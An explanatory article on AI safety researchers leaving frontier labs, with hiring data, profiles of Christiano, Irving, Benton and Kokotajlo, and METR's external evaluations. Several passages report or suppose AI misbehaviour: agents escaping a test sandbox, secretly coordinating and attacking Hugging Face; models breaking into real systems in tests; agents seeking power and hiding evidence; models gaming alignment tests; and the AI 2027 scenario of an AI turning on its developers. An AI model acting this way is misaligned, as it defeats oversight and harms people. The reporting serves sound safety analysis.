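# Safety researchers who leave frontier AI labs for nonprofits, policy work and independent research

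## The talent drain dispute and what the figures on hiring and leaving show

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each also employs people to do safety work, which is technical research, evaluation or policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Nonprofits, university groups and government institutes do safety work too, with far less money, and they recruit from the same small pool.

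Critics say the labs cause a talent drain by taking safety researchers away from outside bodies where they would do more good. Some critics inside effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded and staffed much of the field, describe its AI programmes as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic. But people also leave the labs for nonprofits, government, policy work or independent research. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and went on to lead a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and Miles Brundage left OpenAI for independent policy research. These departures bear directly on whether the drain is real, but they are difficult to use as evidence.

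### What the drain argument has to establish

The complaint holds only if three things are true. Labs must hire many safety researchers from outside organizations, not just new graduates or each other's staff. Those researchers must be ones who would have done more good outside the labs. The number of people who return must also be too small to make up for the loss.

It is undisputed that the labs can outbid other employers. Schneier makes this point about universities in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, noting that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025, and that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Few safety researchers get offers that large, but nonprofits competing with labs for staff face the same problem as universities.

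The claim about value is harder to assess because it depends on what the researcher would have done without the lab job. Sometimes the alternative was another lab rather than the nonprofit critics tend to picture, so turning down the job would not have given an outside organisation a researcher. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls weighing Anthropic's job offer against a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team, and leaning towards OpenAI until a conversation with an Anthropic co-founder.

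Departures from the labs can't show how many people the labs hire from outside; only hiring records could. They are direct evidence of whether enough people come back to outside work, provided someone counts all of them and not just the ones who post about it. They also give partial but useful evidence about the value of working in each place, since a person who has done safety work in both can compare what each allowed. But the people who leave are mostly those who expected to do better outside, so their experience probably makes outside work look more attractive than it would be for a typical lab researcher.

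### Who gets noticed

Researchers who announce their exits are a biased sample of those who leave, and those who leave don't represent the range of opinion at the labs. Some go quietly. Vendrov's account of October 2022 to May 2023, for example, appeared only in October 2026. It mostly covers emotionally intense moments, partly because sharing those doesn't breach the spirit of the confidentiality agreements Vendrov signed. Many other former employees have presumably written nothing.

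Some safety researchers share the leavers' concerns but stay. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives, two of the company's safety leads publicly backed parts of what Coxon had written, but neither resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported both replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Counting resignations to measure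 alarm inside the labs would have missed nearly all of them.

A third distortion comes from giving the labs no credit for training researchers. Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic after finishing a PhD and left two years later, in February 2026. According to Sharma's resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, the work there included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If a nonprofit had hired Sharma the next week, much of what it gained would have been experience that Anthropic had paid for, so counting the hire only as the return of lost talent would be misleading.

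### Four kinds of departure

News coverage tends to group all departures together. In February 2026, CNN covered Sharma's exit in the same story as those of an OpenAI researcher who objected to advertising in ChatGPT and of two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI. The talent drain dispute depends on which job each person left and which job, if any, they took next.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. The move counts as reverse flow because it took a safety researcher from a lab to an outside organisation. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious.

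Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 was far better known, but it added no one to the safety field outside the labs. Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on long-term risks. Both resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he chose another frontier lab, joining Anthropic within the month, as Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) reported.

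Sharma's case is different again. The letter announced plans for writing, perhaps a poetry degree, and work in facilitation and coaching, and the post that carried it announced a period of silence. No later safety post had become public by early December 2026. The labs lost a safety researcher and, as far as anyone can tell, nobody else gained one. (Some coverage also inflated the loss. Anthropic told CNN that Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, was neither head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.)

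Coxon worked on capabilities, not safety. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the resignation post, in which Coxon describes three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so Coxon's job was making models more capable. The resignation removed someone from capabilities work and did not change the number of safety researchers. It was also probably the most visible resignation of the year. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for the posts at 100 million people. Benton, a safety researcher who did move from a lab to an outside body, had planned to explain the move later but did so that week because of Coxon.

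### Counting people instead of headlines

The broadest figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki Data's finding that Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind hired about 2, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

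DeepMind's ratio is for the third quarter of 2026 and the other three are for 2025, so ranking all four together is questionable. Zeki worked from public information, which may undercount staff, and left out managers and executives. Most important for the talent drain dispute, the figures combine safety researchers with everyone else who builds models, so a researcher who goes to METR counts the same as an engineer who goes to Meta.

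The ratio also depends on both how fast a company is growing and how often its people quit. If a company grows by a fraction *g* in a year and loses a fraction *r* of its starting staff, it has to hire *g + r*, so its ratio is *(g + r)/r*. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering headcount at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Combined with the ratios, those rates imply that Anthropic loses roughly 7% of its starting staff in a year and OpenAI 21%. That difference is large, but smaller than the ratios of 22 and 5.7 suggest. If Anthropic kept its 7% loss rate but grew only as fast as DeepMind, at 27% a year, its ratio would drop below 5. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are multi-year averages and the ratios cover a single year. People do seem to leave Anthropic less often, but much of its high ratio comes from fast hiring.

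Zeki's most useful finding on the talent drain may be where people went. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. The remaining 40% went everywhere else, including start-ups, universities and nonprofits. The reasons researchers give fit that pattern. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, they care about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical approach, as well as money. Of the non-financial attractions, a nonprofit can usually compete only on technical freedom.

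There is less data on people who work in safety. One analyst reviewed the profiles of 647 alumni of nine safety fellowships, the training programmes through which many people enter the field, and estimated that about 4.5% of them, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. This estimate is relevant to the worry that fellowships train people who then build more powerful models. It does not measure the talent drain, which concerns alumni who join the labs' safety teams, because it excludes them by design. The analyst also produced the estimate quickly, using AI tools and subjective judgements about who counted as working in safety.

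Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count the labs' safety staff and calls the result a rough estimate (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. The summary also notes that the count does not define "safety role", and that reports put xAI's team at two or three people and OpenAI's at around 200.

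The missing definition matters a great deal. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 full-time equivalents in technical safety work across the whole field, including 15 at OpenAI. Fifteen and 200 can't both describe the same kind of job, and a few months of hiring would not close the gap. The lower figure covers only technical research, and its compiler estimated the size of some lab teams from their published output and conceded that the numbers might be too low. The 200 figure may include policy staff or people who deal with everyday misuse. Guesses about how much safety talent is concentrated at one company are even rougher. One participant in an online argument about Anthropic's influence used private spreadsheets to estimate that the company had about 55% of effective altruism's safety talent, weighted by ability.

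The drain argument depends most on how many safety researchers move from outside bodies to labs each year and how many move back, but none of these sources gives those numbers. Without them, a series of well-known exits proves very little. Suppose, for illustration, that outside bodies employ 400 safety researchers. In one year the labs hire 60 of them, and 12 lab researchers move to outside bodies. That is one a month, enough for regular resignation letters and press profiles, yet the outside bodies have lost a net 48 people, or 12% of their staff. If 60 newcomers then arrive from fellowships, outside headcount ends the year at 412, but beginners have replaced experienced people. To make up for the loss without the newcomers, each of the 12 returners would have to contribute as much as five of the people who left. Lab experience might make some of them that valuable, but it is unlikely to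 do so for all twelve.

The claim about beginners is plausible. An April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs projected that technical fellowships would turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and found that organisations didn't have enough senior researchers to supervise them. If that's right, outside organisations are hurt most when mentors leave, and a headcount would barely show those losses.

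### The case for going in

Joe Carlsmith is an especially clear example of the drain. Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, led its research on how much was at stake in advanced AI, and left for Anthropic in late 2025. Carlsmith wrote at length about the reasons for and against the move.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains the decision to take a job helping to design the document that sets out the intended character and behaviour of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Carlsmith saw this as a technical and philosophical problem that suited a philosopher's training, and wanted direct contact with frontier development after years of writing about it from a distance. Carlsmith gave some weight to the objection that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey such a document,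 in which case improving it doesn't help much, but thought the work worth trying anyway.

Carlsmith tentatively thought that Anthropic as a whole does more good than harm, mainly because a frontier lab can do some things better than others can. It can study the most advanced models and publish the results, set an example for the industry, and argue for regulation with unusual credibility. Setting an example may be the weakest of these reasons. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, from December 2026, reports a letter in which Shaya Zarkesh told former colleagues that Anthropic's standards may have little reach if rival labs don't trust and communicate with one another. Carlsmith was also wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

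The post also raises the concern that Anthropic might already be absorbing too much of the field's talent. Carlsmith lists several ways this could do harm: groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company, unhealthy status dynamics, too many people exposed to one organisation's failure, and the possibility that researchers would be more useful spread out. Carlsmith calls the concern real, but replies that this particular job is notably better at Anthropic than anywhere else and that having many safety-minded colleagues in one place has some advantages. Beyond that, Carlsmith is "mostly just biting the bullet".

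That's reasonable as an answer about one person's career, since nobody at a nonprofit gets to write Claude's governing document. But it doesn't answer the collective complaint, because a hundred people could each be right that Anthropic is their own best option while the organisations they leave grow weaker. Carlsmith came close to saying so when he warned in a footnote that comparing today's world with one without Anthropic requires imagining what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. The critics care about that counterfactual, and he doesn't try to work it out in the post.

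Nicholas Carlini, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025, also gave a practical reason to choose a lab. Carlini wrote in *career update* that someone who joins a lab and hates it can leave after two months without hurting anyone else. Starting a nonprofit would have meant committing for two or three years, to avoid wasting donors' money and other people's time. For a researcher unsure where to go, this difference favours the labs even when the two jobs look equally valuable. But leaving a lab may be harder than this argument suggests. Carlsmith worried that a lab salary and shares in the company could distort a person's judgement, and planned to manage personal finances so that leaving would stay comfortable.

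Carlsmith also settled the terms for public writing before starting. Anthropic has to approve anything specifically about Carlsmith's work there. Carlsmith can publish freely on everything else, including AI, but has to make clear that the views are personal and keep the communications staff informally updated about AI-related pieces. The post was an early test of this arrangement. In it, Carlsmith gives a double-digit probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future, and says no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. Carlsmith still expected confidential information, social pressure and lack of time to get in the way of writing, and wrote that failing to publish enough under these terms would be a strong reason to leave.

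## Paul Christiano, the Alignment Research Center and METR

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and ran its language model alignment team. The best-known product of those years is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI later used this method to train ChatGPT. Christiano left in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, which he made public on April 27 in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021).

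### Why Christiano left

Three days later, Christiano opened a question-and-answer thread, *AMA*, where a reader asked why several people had left OpenAI at around the same time. He replied that he had mostly wanted to return to conceptual and theoretical problems in alignment, and he thought OpenAI was not the best place to work on them. He would probably have left sooner, but another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, left first and Christiano ended up managing the alignment team.

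Christiano also left partly because many of the people he used to talk to at OpenAI had gone, which gave him less reason to stay and more reason to talk to people elsewhere. The departures had also shaken up OpenAI's safety work, and it felt to him like an unusually good time to change who managed his team, though he added that this might have been a rationalisation.

After leaving OpenAI, Christiano still thought it was a good place to do applied alignment, meaning work on making the best current models behave as intended. He argued that people might fail at alignment even if it isn't very hard, by doing a poor job in a rush, and that teams with practice on real models are the best protection against that. If alignment does need big new ideas, the same teams would have to test and adopt them. His advice depended on such a team lasting, but Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's team,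 quit three years later.

Christiano's exit is weak evidence that safety researchers in general do more good outside frontier labs. He thought that about his own kind of research, but said nearly the opposite about applied work.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In the same thread, Christiano gave roughly even odds that someone could devise an alignment algorithm that looks on paper as if it should just work. He thought most people around him considered this unlikely but were happy for him to try.

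ARC first worked on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in a long report in December 2021. A capable model may have information that its developers lack, and the problem is how to train it to report that information.

The report's main example is a diamond in a vault. An AI system runs the vault's defences, and the owners check on the diamond through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and sticks a photograph of it in front of the lens, the owners still see a diamond. The AI, which has to predict what everything in the vault will do, may well have inferred that the diamond is gone.

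The obvious remedy is to train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where the owners know the answer. But this could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the AI knows, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in every case the owners can judge correctly, so the training data can't favour the direct translator. Their answers differ only when somebody fools the camera, in which case the human simulator says the diamond is still there.

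Christiano gave up access to large models when he left OpenAI, but he hardly needed it for this project. A researcher proposed a training method, and then someone tried to describe a plausible way in which a powerful system trained with it would still end up as a human simulator. One plausible failure was enough to make them start over. ARC was asking about the worst case, including systems far more capable than any that existed in 2021, so an experiment on OpenAI's latest model would have settled little.

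The results so far are modest. In early 2022 ARC ran a contest for solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes, but no proposal solved the problem. It then moved to what it calls heuristic arguments, which are explanations of a model's behavior that fall short of proof but still allow predictions. In the vault example, the usual explanation for the picture on the screen is that a diamond is there. If that explanation doesn't account for today's picture, people can tell that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

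Some of this work has been tested in experiments. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who had also come to ARC from OpenAI, tried to estimate how often small language models would produce outputs too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling. A method that modelled the networks' internal activity did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, a standard statistical technique that concentrates on the inputs most likely to produce the output. The finding is useful, but it is still far from a method that a lab could use to examine a frontier model.

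### Government work and the OpenAI board

In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The following year the government renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and he stayed on as an adviser. His work there included evaluating frontier models, including for abilities relevant to national security. In *Paul Christiano*, a short biography on the website of the research training programme MATS, he describes himself as both ARC's executive director and an adviser to CAISI.

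Christiano returned to OpenAI on September 9, 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

The same day, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these subjective beliefs, with no precise model behind them. He reasoned that labs could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years, and that automated researchers could then improve their own successors very quickly. Labs also train agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide evidence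 of what they have done. Faster progress would make this problem harder to fix and leave less room for mistakes.

He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because a developer can do a lot on its own, such as slowing down or publishing evidence about risk, while governments work on coordination. He said that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

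In 2021 a reader asked Christiano to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world, and to explain how. One of his answers was that he might have given social cover to irresponsible projects that wanted to look as if they were contributing to alignment. A seat on OpenAI's board carries a much greater risk of this than a research paper does. It also gives him a formal role in overseeing a frontier lab's decisions, which neither ARC nor CAISI could offer. After three months, it is too early to tell whether the risk or the oversight role will matter more.

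The appointment gave OpenAI an experienced overseer but also deprived CAISI of an experienced evaluator. Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, whichever company made the model. Evaluating models had been a large part of his work at CAISI.

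### Geoffrey Irving's route through government

Irving, whose exit from OpenAI had delayed Christiano's, took a similar path in Britain. He had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. In December 2023 he left DeepMind for the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), where he started work in April 2024. He argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination on AI is important and under-resourced.

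Irving seems to have had no regrets about working at AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls it his favourite job to date and the first organisation he had worked in, after OpenAI and DeepMind, where people so uniformly took AI seriously and wanted to make the world better. He left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research.

That nonprofit, Resolution, works on alignment ideas that its founders think others neglect. Irving thinks the labs' own alignment plans might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. The founding team comes largely from the institute's alignment group, which ran a £30 million research funding programme, and from Timaeus, an existing alignment nonprofit. Irving's move in 2023 was a clear case of reverse flow. Resolution mostly recruited people who already worked outside the labs, and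 the government institute lost several of its alignment researchers to it.

### From ARC Evals to METR

Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led a second project at ARC, called ARC Evals, which had little in common with ARC's theoretical research. It tested whether models could do dangerous things. In early 2023, before GPT-4 was released, ARC Evals tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI gave the team early versions of GPT-4 but did not let them fine-tune the model or test the version it eventually released.

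This is external evaluation, in which an organisation that the lab does not control tests its models or checks its safety claims. It requires access to the lab's newest models, so Barnes's team, unlike ARC's theorists, needed the labs to cooperate. The project separated from ARC in late 2023 and took the name METR. Christiano served as a technical adviser and board member, but according to METR's *Paul Christiano* page he is no longer affiliated.

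Benton, who left Anthropic for METR in 2026, thought that even holding AI progress at its current pace would be a win, and that the technical means to do so could be built. But political will was missing, and so was legal cover, since companies that agreed to restrain themselves together might break antitrust law. Benton doubted that political will would develop while nobody outside the companies could see their most advanced work, because a lab could lose control of its systems and the public might never find out. At METR, Benton hoped to change the companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind at about the same time, and International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that both were moving into independent safety research.

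Benton's plan depends on how much METR can actually see. Two cases from 2026 give a fairly good idea.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a 37-page post-mortem on August 26. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, published 91 pages of their own (Fortune, 2026).

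For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back for two more after they asked how it had put the data together, and for another two after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. They obtained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. From these they established that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

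An outsider with no access could not have found this out, and the repeat visits suggest that OpenAI responded when the team complained. But the limits were considerable:

- OpenAI defined the dates in scope. Earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes all fell outside the investigation.
- It could redact anything that wasn't public. The private report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one.
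- There was far too much material for three people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. Its reliance on good relationships with the companies may be a bigger problem than money. In a footnote, METR said that its work depends on these relationships and that it knew its investigation might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It admitted that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing public contradicts them, but a team with a legal right of entry would not have had to make those judgement calls.

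### Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much less material to work from in its October review of Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of a report that Anthropic had written about itself, and they called the exercise relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

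The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even light access to the private version was useful.

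By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had changed the terms, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, desks and internal tools, but Anthropic could still require some redactions.

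METR used that access to examine how far AI was automating Anthropic's own research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opened with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR saw much more in November than in October, when it could publish everything it wanted to say about the little it had seen, but the public had to take most of the November evidence on trust.

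METR's scrutiny can have effects that don't depend on what it publishes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and had found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth case in transcripts the search had missed, while they were assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, far more than six visitors could have covered.

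### How independent is METR?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't a check at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke its authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors don't need the bank's permission to stay.

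METR's published conclusions don't look shaped by the labs' interests. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The complaint that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because nothing METR has published shows that it could continue its reviews if Anthropic wanted to end them.

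Recruiting from the labs pulls in both directions here. Someone like Benton knows where to look, and also has friends among the people whose work METR inspects. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. A former employee who kept Anthropic shares would fail it, so for some researchers a move to METR may cost a good deal more than the difference in salary. (Coxon had no such choice to make, having left Anthropic two months before any equity vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.)

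Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the report on latent knowledge and was later one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, thinks talk of auditing is premature. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies don't make the kind of standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game it. Greater access, or even a law that guaranteed it, wouldn't solve this. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that researchers can argue about it and work out standards. Most of the best evidence in METR's November assessment is blacked out, so other researchers have very little to argue about.

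## Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo's work since leaving OpenAI has required far less from the labs than METR's work has. He forecasts how AI will develop and argues in public about what to do, neither of which requires access to unreleased models. But he needs to be free to criticise his former employer, and OpenAI's exit terms in 2024 would have made that very expensive.

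Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his work included forecasting the future of AI. He resigned in April 2024. He told a Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely about the industry and where it was heading.

Kokotajlo lost confidence in OpenAI gradually. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that Kokotajlo's worries predated November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Three board members focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) then lost their seats. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo had no inside knowledge of what happened in the boardroom, but he thought that Altman and OpenAI's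 president, Greg Brockman, had been consolidating power since then. He also described a chilling effect on research about AGI risk, with communications and lobbying staff gaining influence over what researchers could publish.

### The exit agreement

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise the company. Vox obtained the terms in May 2024, and Willison (2024) reproduced the central passage. The ban lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which is the company shares, or rights to shares, they had already earned.

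Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald. *OpenAI exodus*, a post about that year's departures, put it at 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing the equity would have left the family with about $300,000.

He refused to sign. That left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI, but a separate confidentiality agreement still stopped him from revealing what he had learned there.

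OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox story. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Altman as saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they signed. He admitted that the old exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity, and said he hadn't known about it. His promise covered Kokotajlo's shares, so refusing to sign should have cost Kokotajlo nothing. The refusal is still good evidence of how strongly he felt, because at the time he had every reason to expect to lose the money.

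Other former employees had already signed non-disparagement agreements, and releasing them proved awkward. In *Non disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, one describes being released but still barred from acknowledging that the agreement had ever existed. They had to email human resources for permission to mention it, and wondered whether others were keeping quiet for the same reason. The small number of former employees who criticised OpenAI before mid-2024 is therefore weak evidence of how many wanted to.

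### The right-to-warn letter and SB 53

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn". Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted staff to be free to raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets. The most contentious request was that companies shouldn't punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. An employee would often have to judge alone whether those channels had failed.

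Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. The complaint is reasonable, since readers could not tell whether the signatories knew of something alarming or only disagreed with the company's priorities. But the letter was about confidentiality agreements, and anyone still bound by one would have risked a lawsuit by giving details.

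California has since turned part of the request into law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from using contracts or retaliation to silence employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. This protection applies when an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Under the act, such a risk involves a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The employee can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

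SB 53 is narrower than what the letter asked for. It doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR, and its specific protections don't cover an engineer whose job doesn't involve safety incidents. The law also can't be credited to the letter alone, because an earlier California bill, SB 1047, had whistleblower provisions too. Kokotajlo and a former colleague, William Saunders, defended that bill in August 2024, writing to its sponsor that OpenAI's objections "do not seem in good faith". The governor vetoed the bill the following month.

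### Who left OpenAI in 2024

That August, Kokotajlo also told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

The count was an informal estimate by Kokotajlo, who had left four months earlier and still had friends at the company. Goldman reported that OpenAI defended its safety record but didn't give its own number. She also named eight of the people who had left, in addition to Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, so the claim did not rest on his impression alone. The estimate covered only people concerned with future, more powerful systems. Others at OpenAI worked on the safety of current models, and some members of the dissolved Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Kokotajlo suspected that many of those who left shared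 his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

Some of the safety staff who left OpenAI joined other AI companies rather than outside organizations. Cullen O'Keefe clearly did move to an outside organization, becoming director of research at the Institute for Law & AI. But John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic, as Leike had. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Schulman then moved to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Lilian Weng, another senior OpenAI safety figure, also went there.

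### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small research nonprofit. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research, so each generation helps build the next faster. Late in 2027, staff find evidence that their latest system is working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can monitor them, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

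The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would plausibly follow from the previous one. After reaching an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played governments, companies and AI systems, and collected comments from more than 100 people. Writing this way makes forecasters explain how one event leads to another, so critics can challenge a particular step. The risk is that a detailed story seems more likely than it is. Each added event might not happen, so the whole sequence is less likely than any one part of it.

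Separate quantitative forecasts supported the dates. One extrapolated the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same task takes a skilled person. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the total time for endless doublings is

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*

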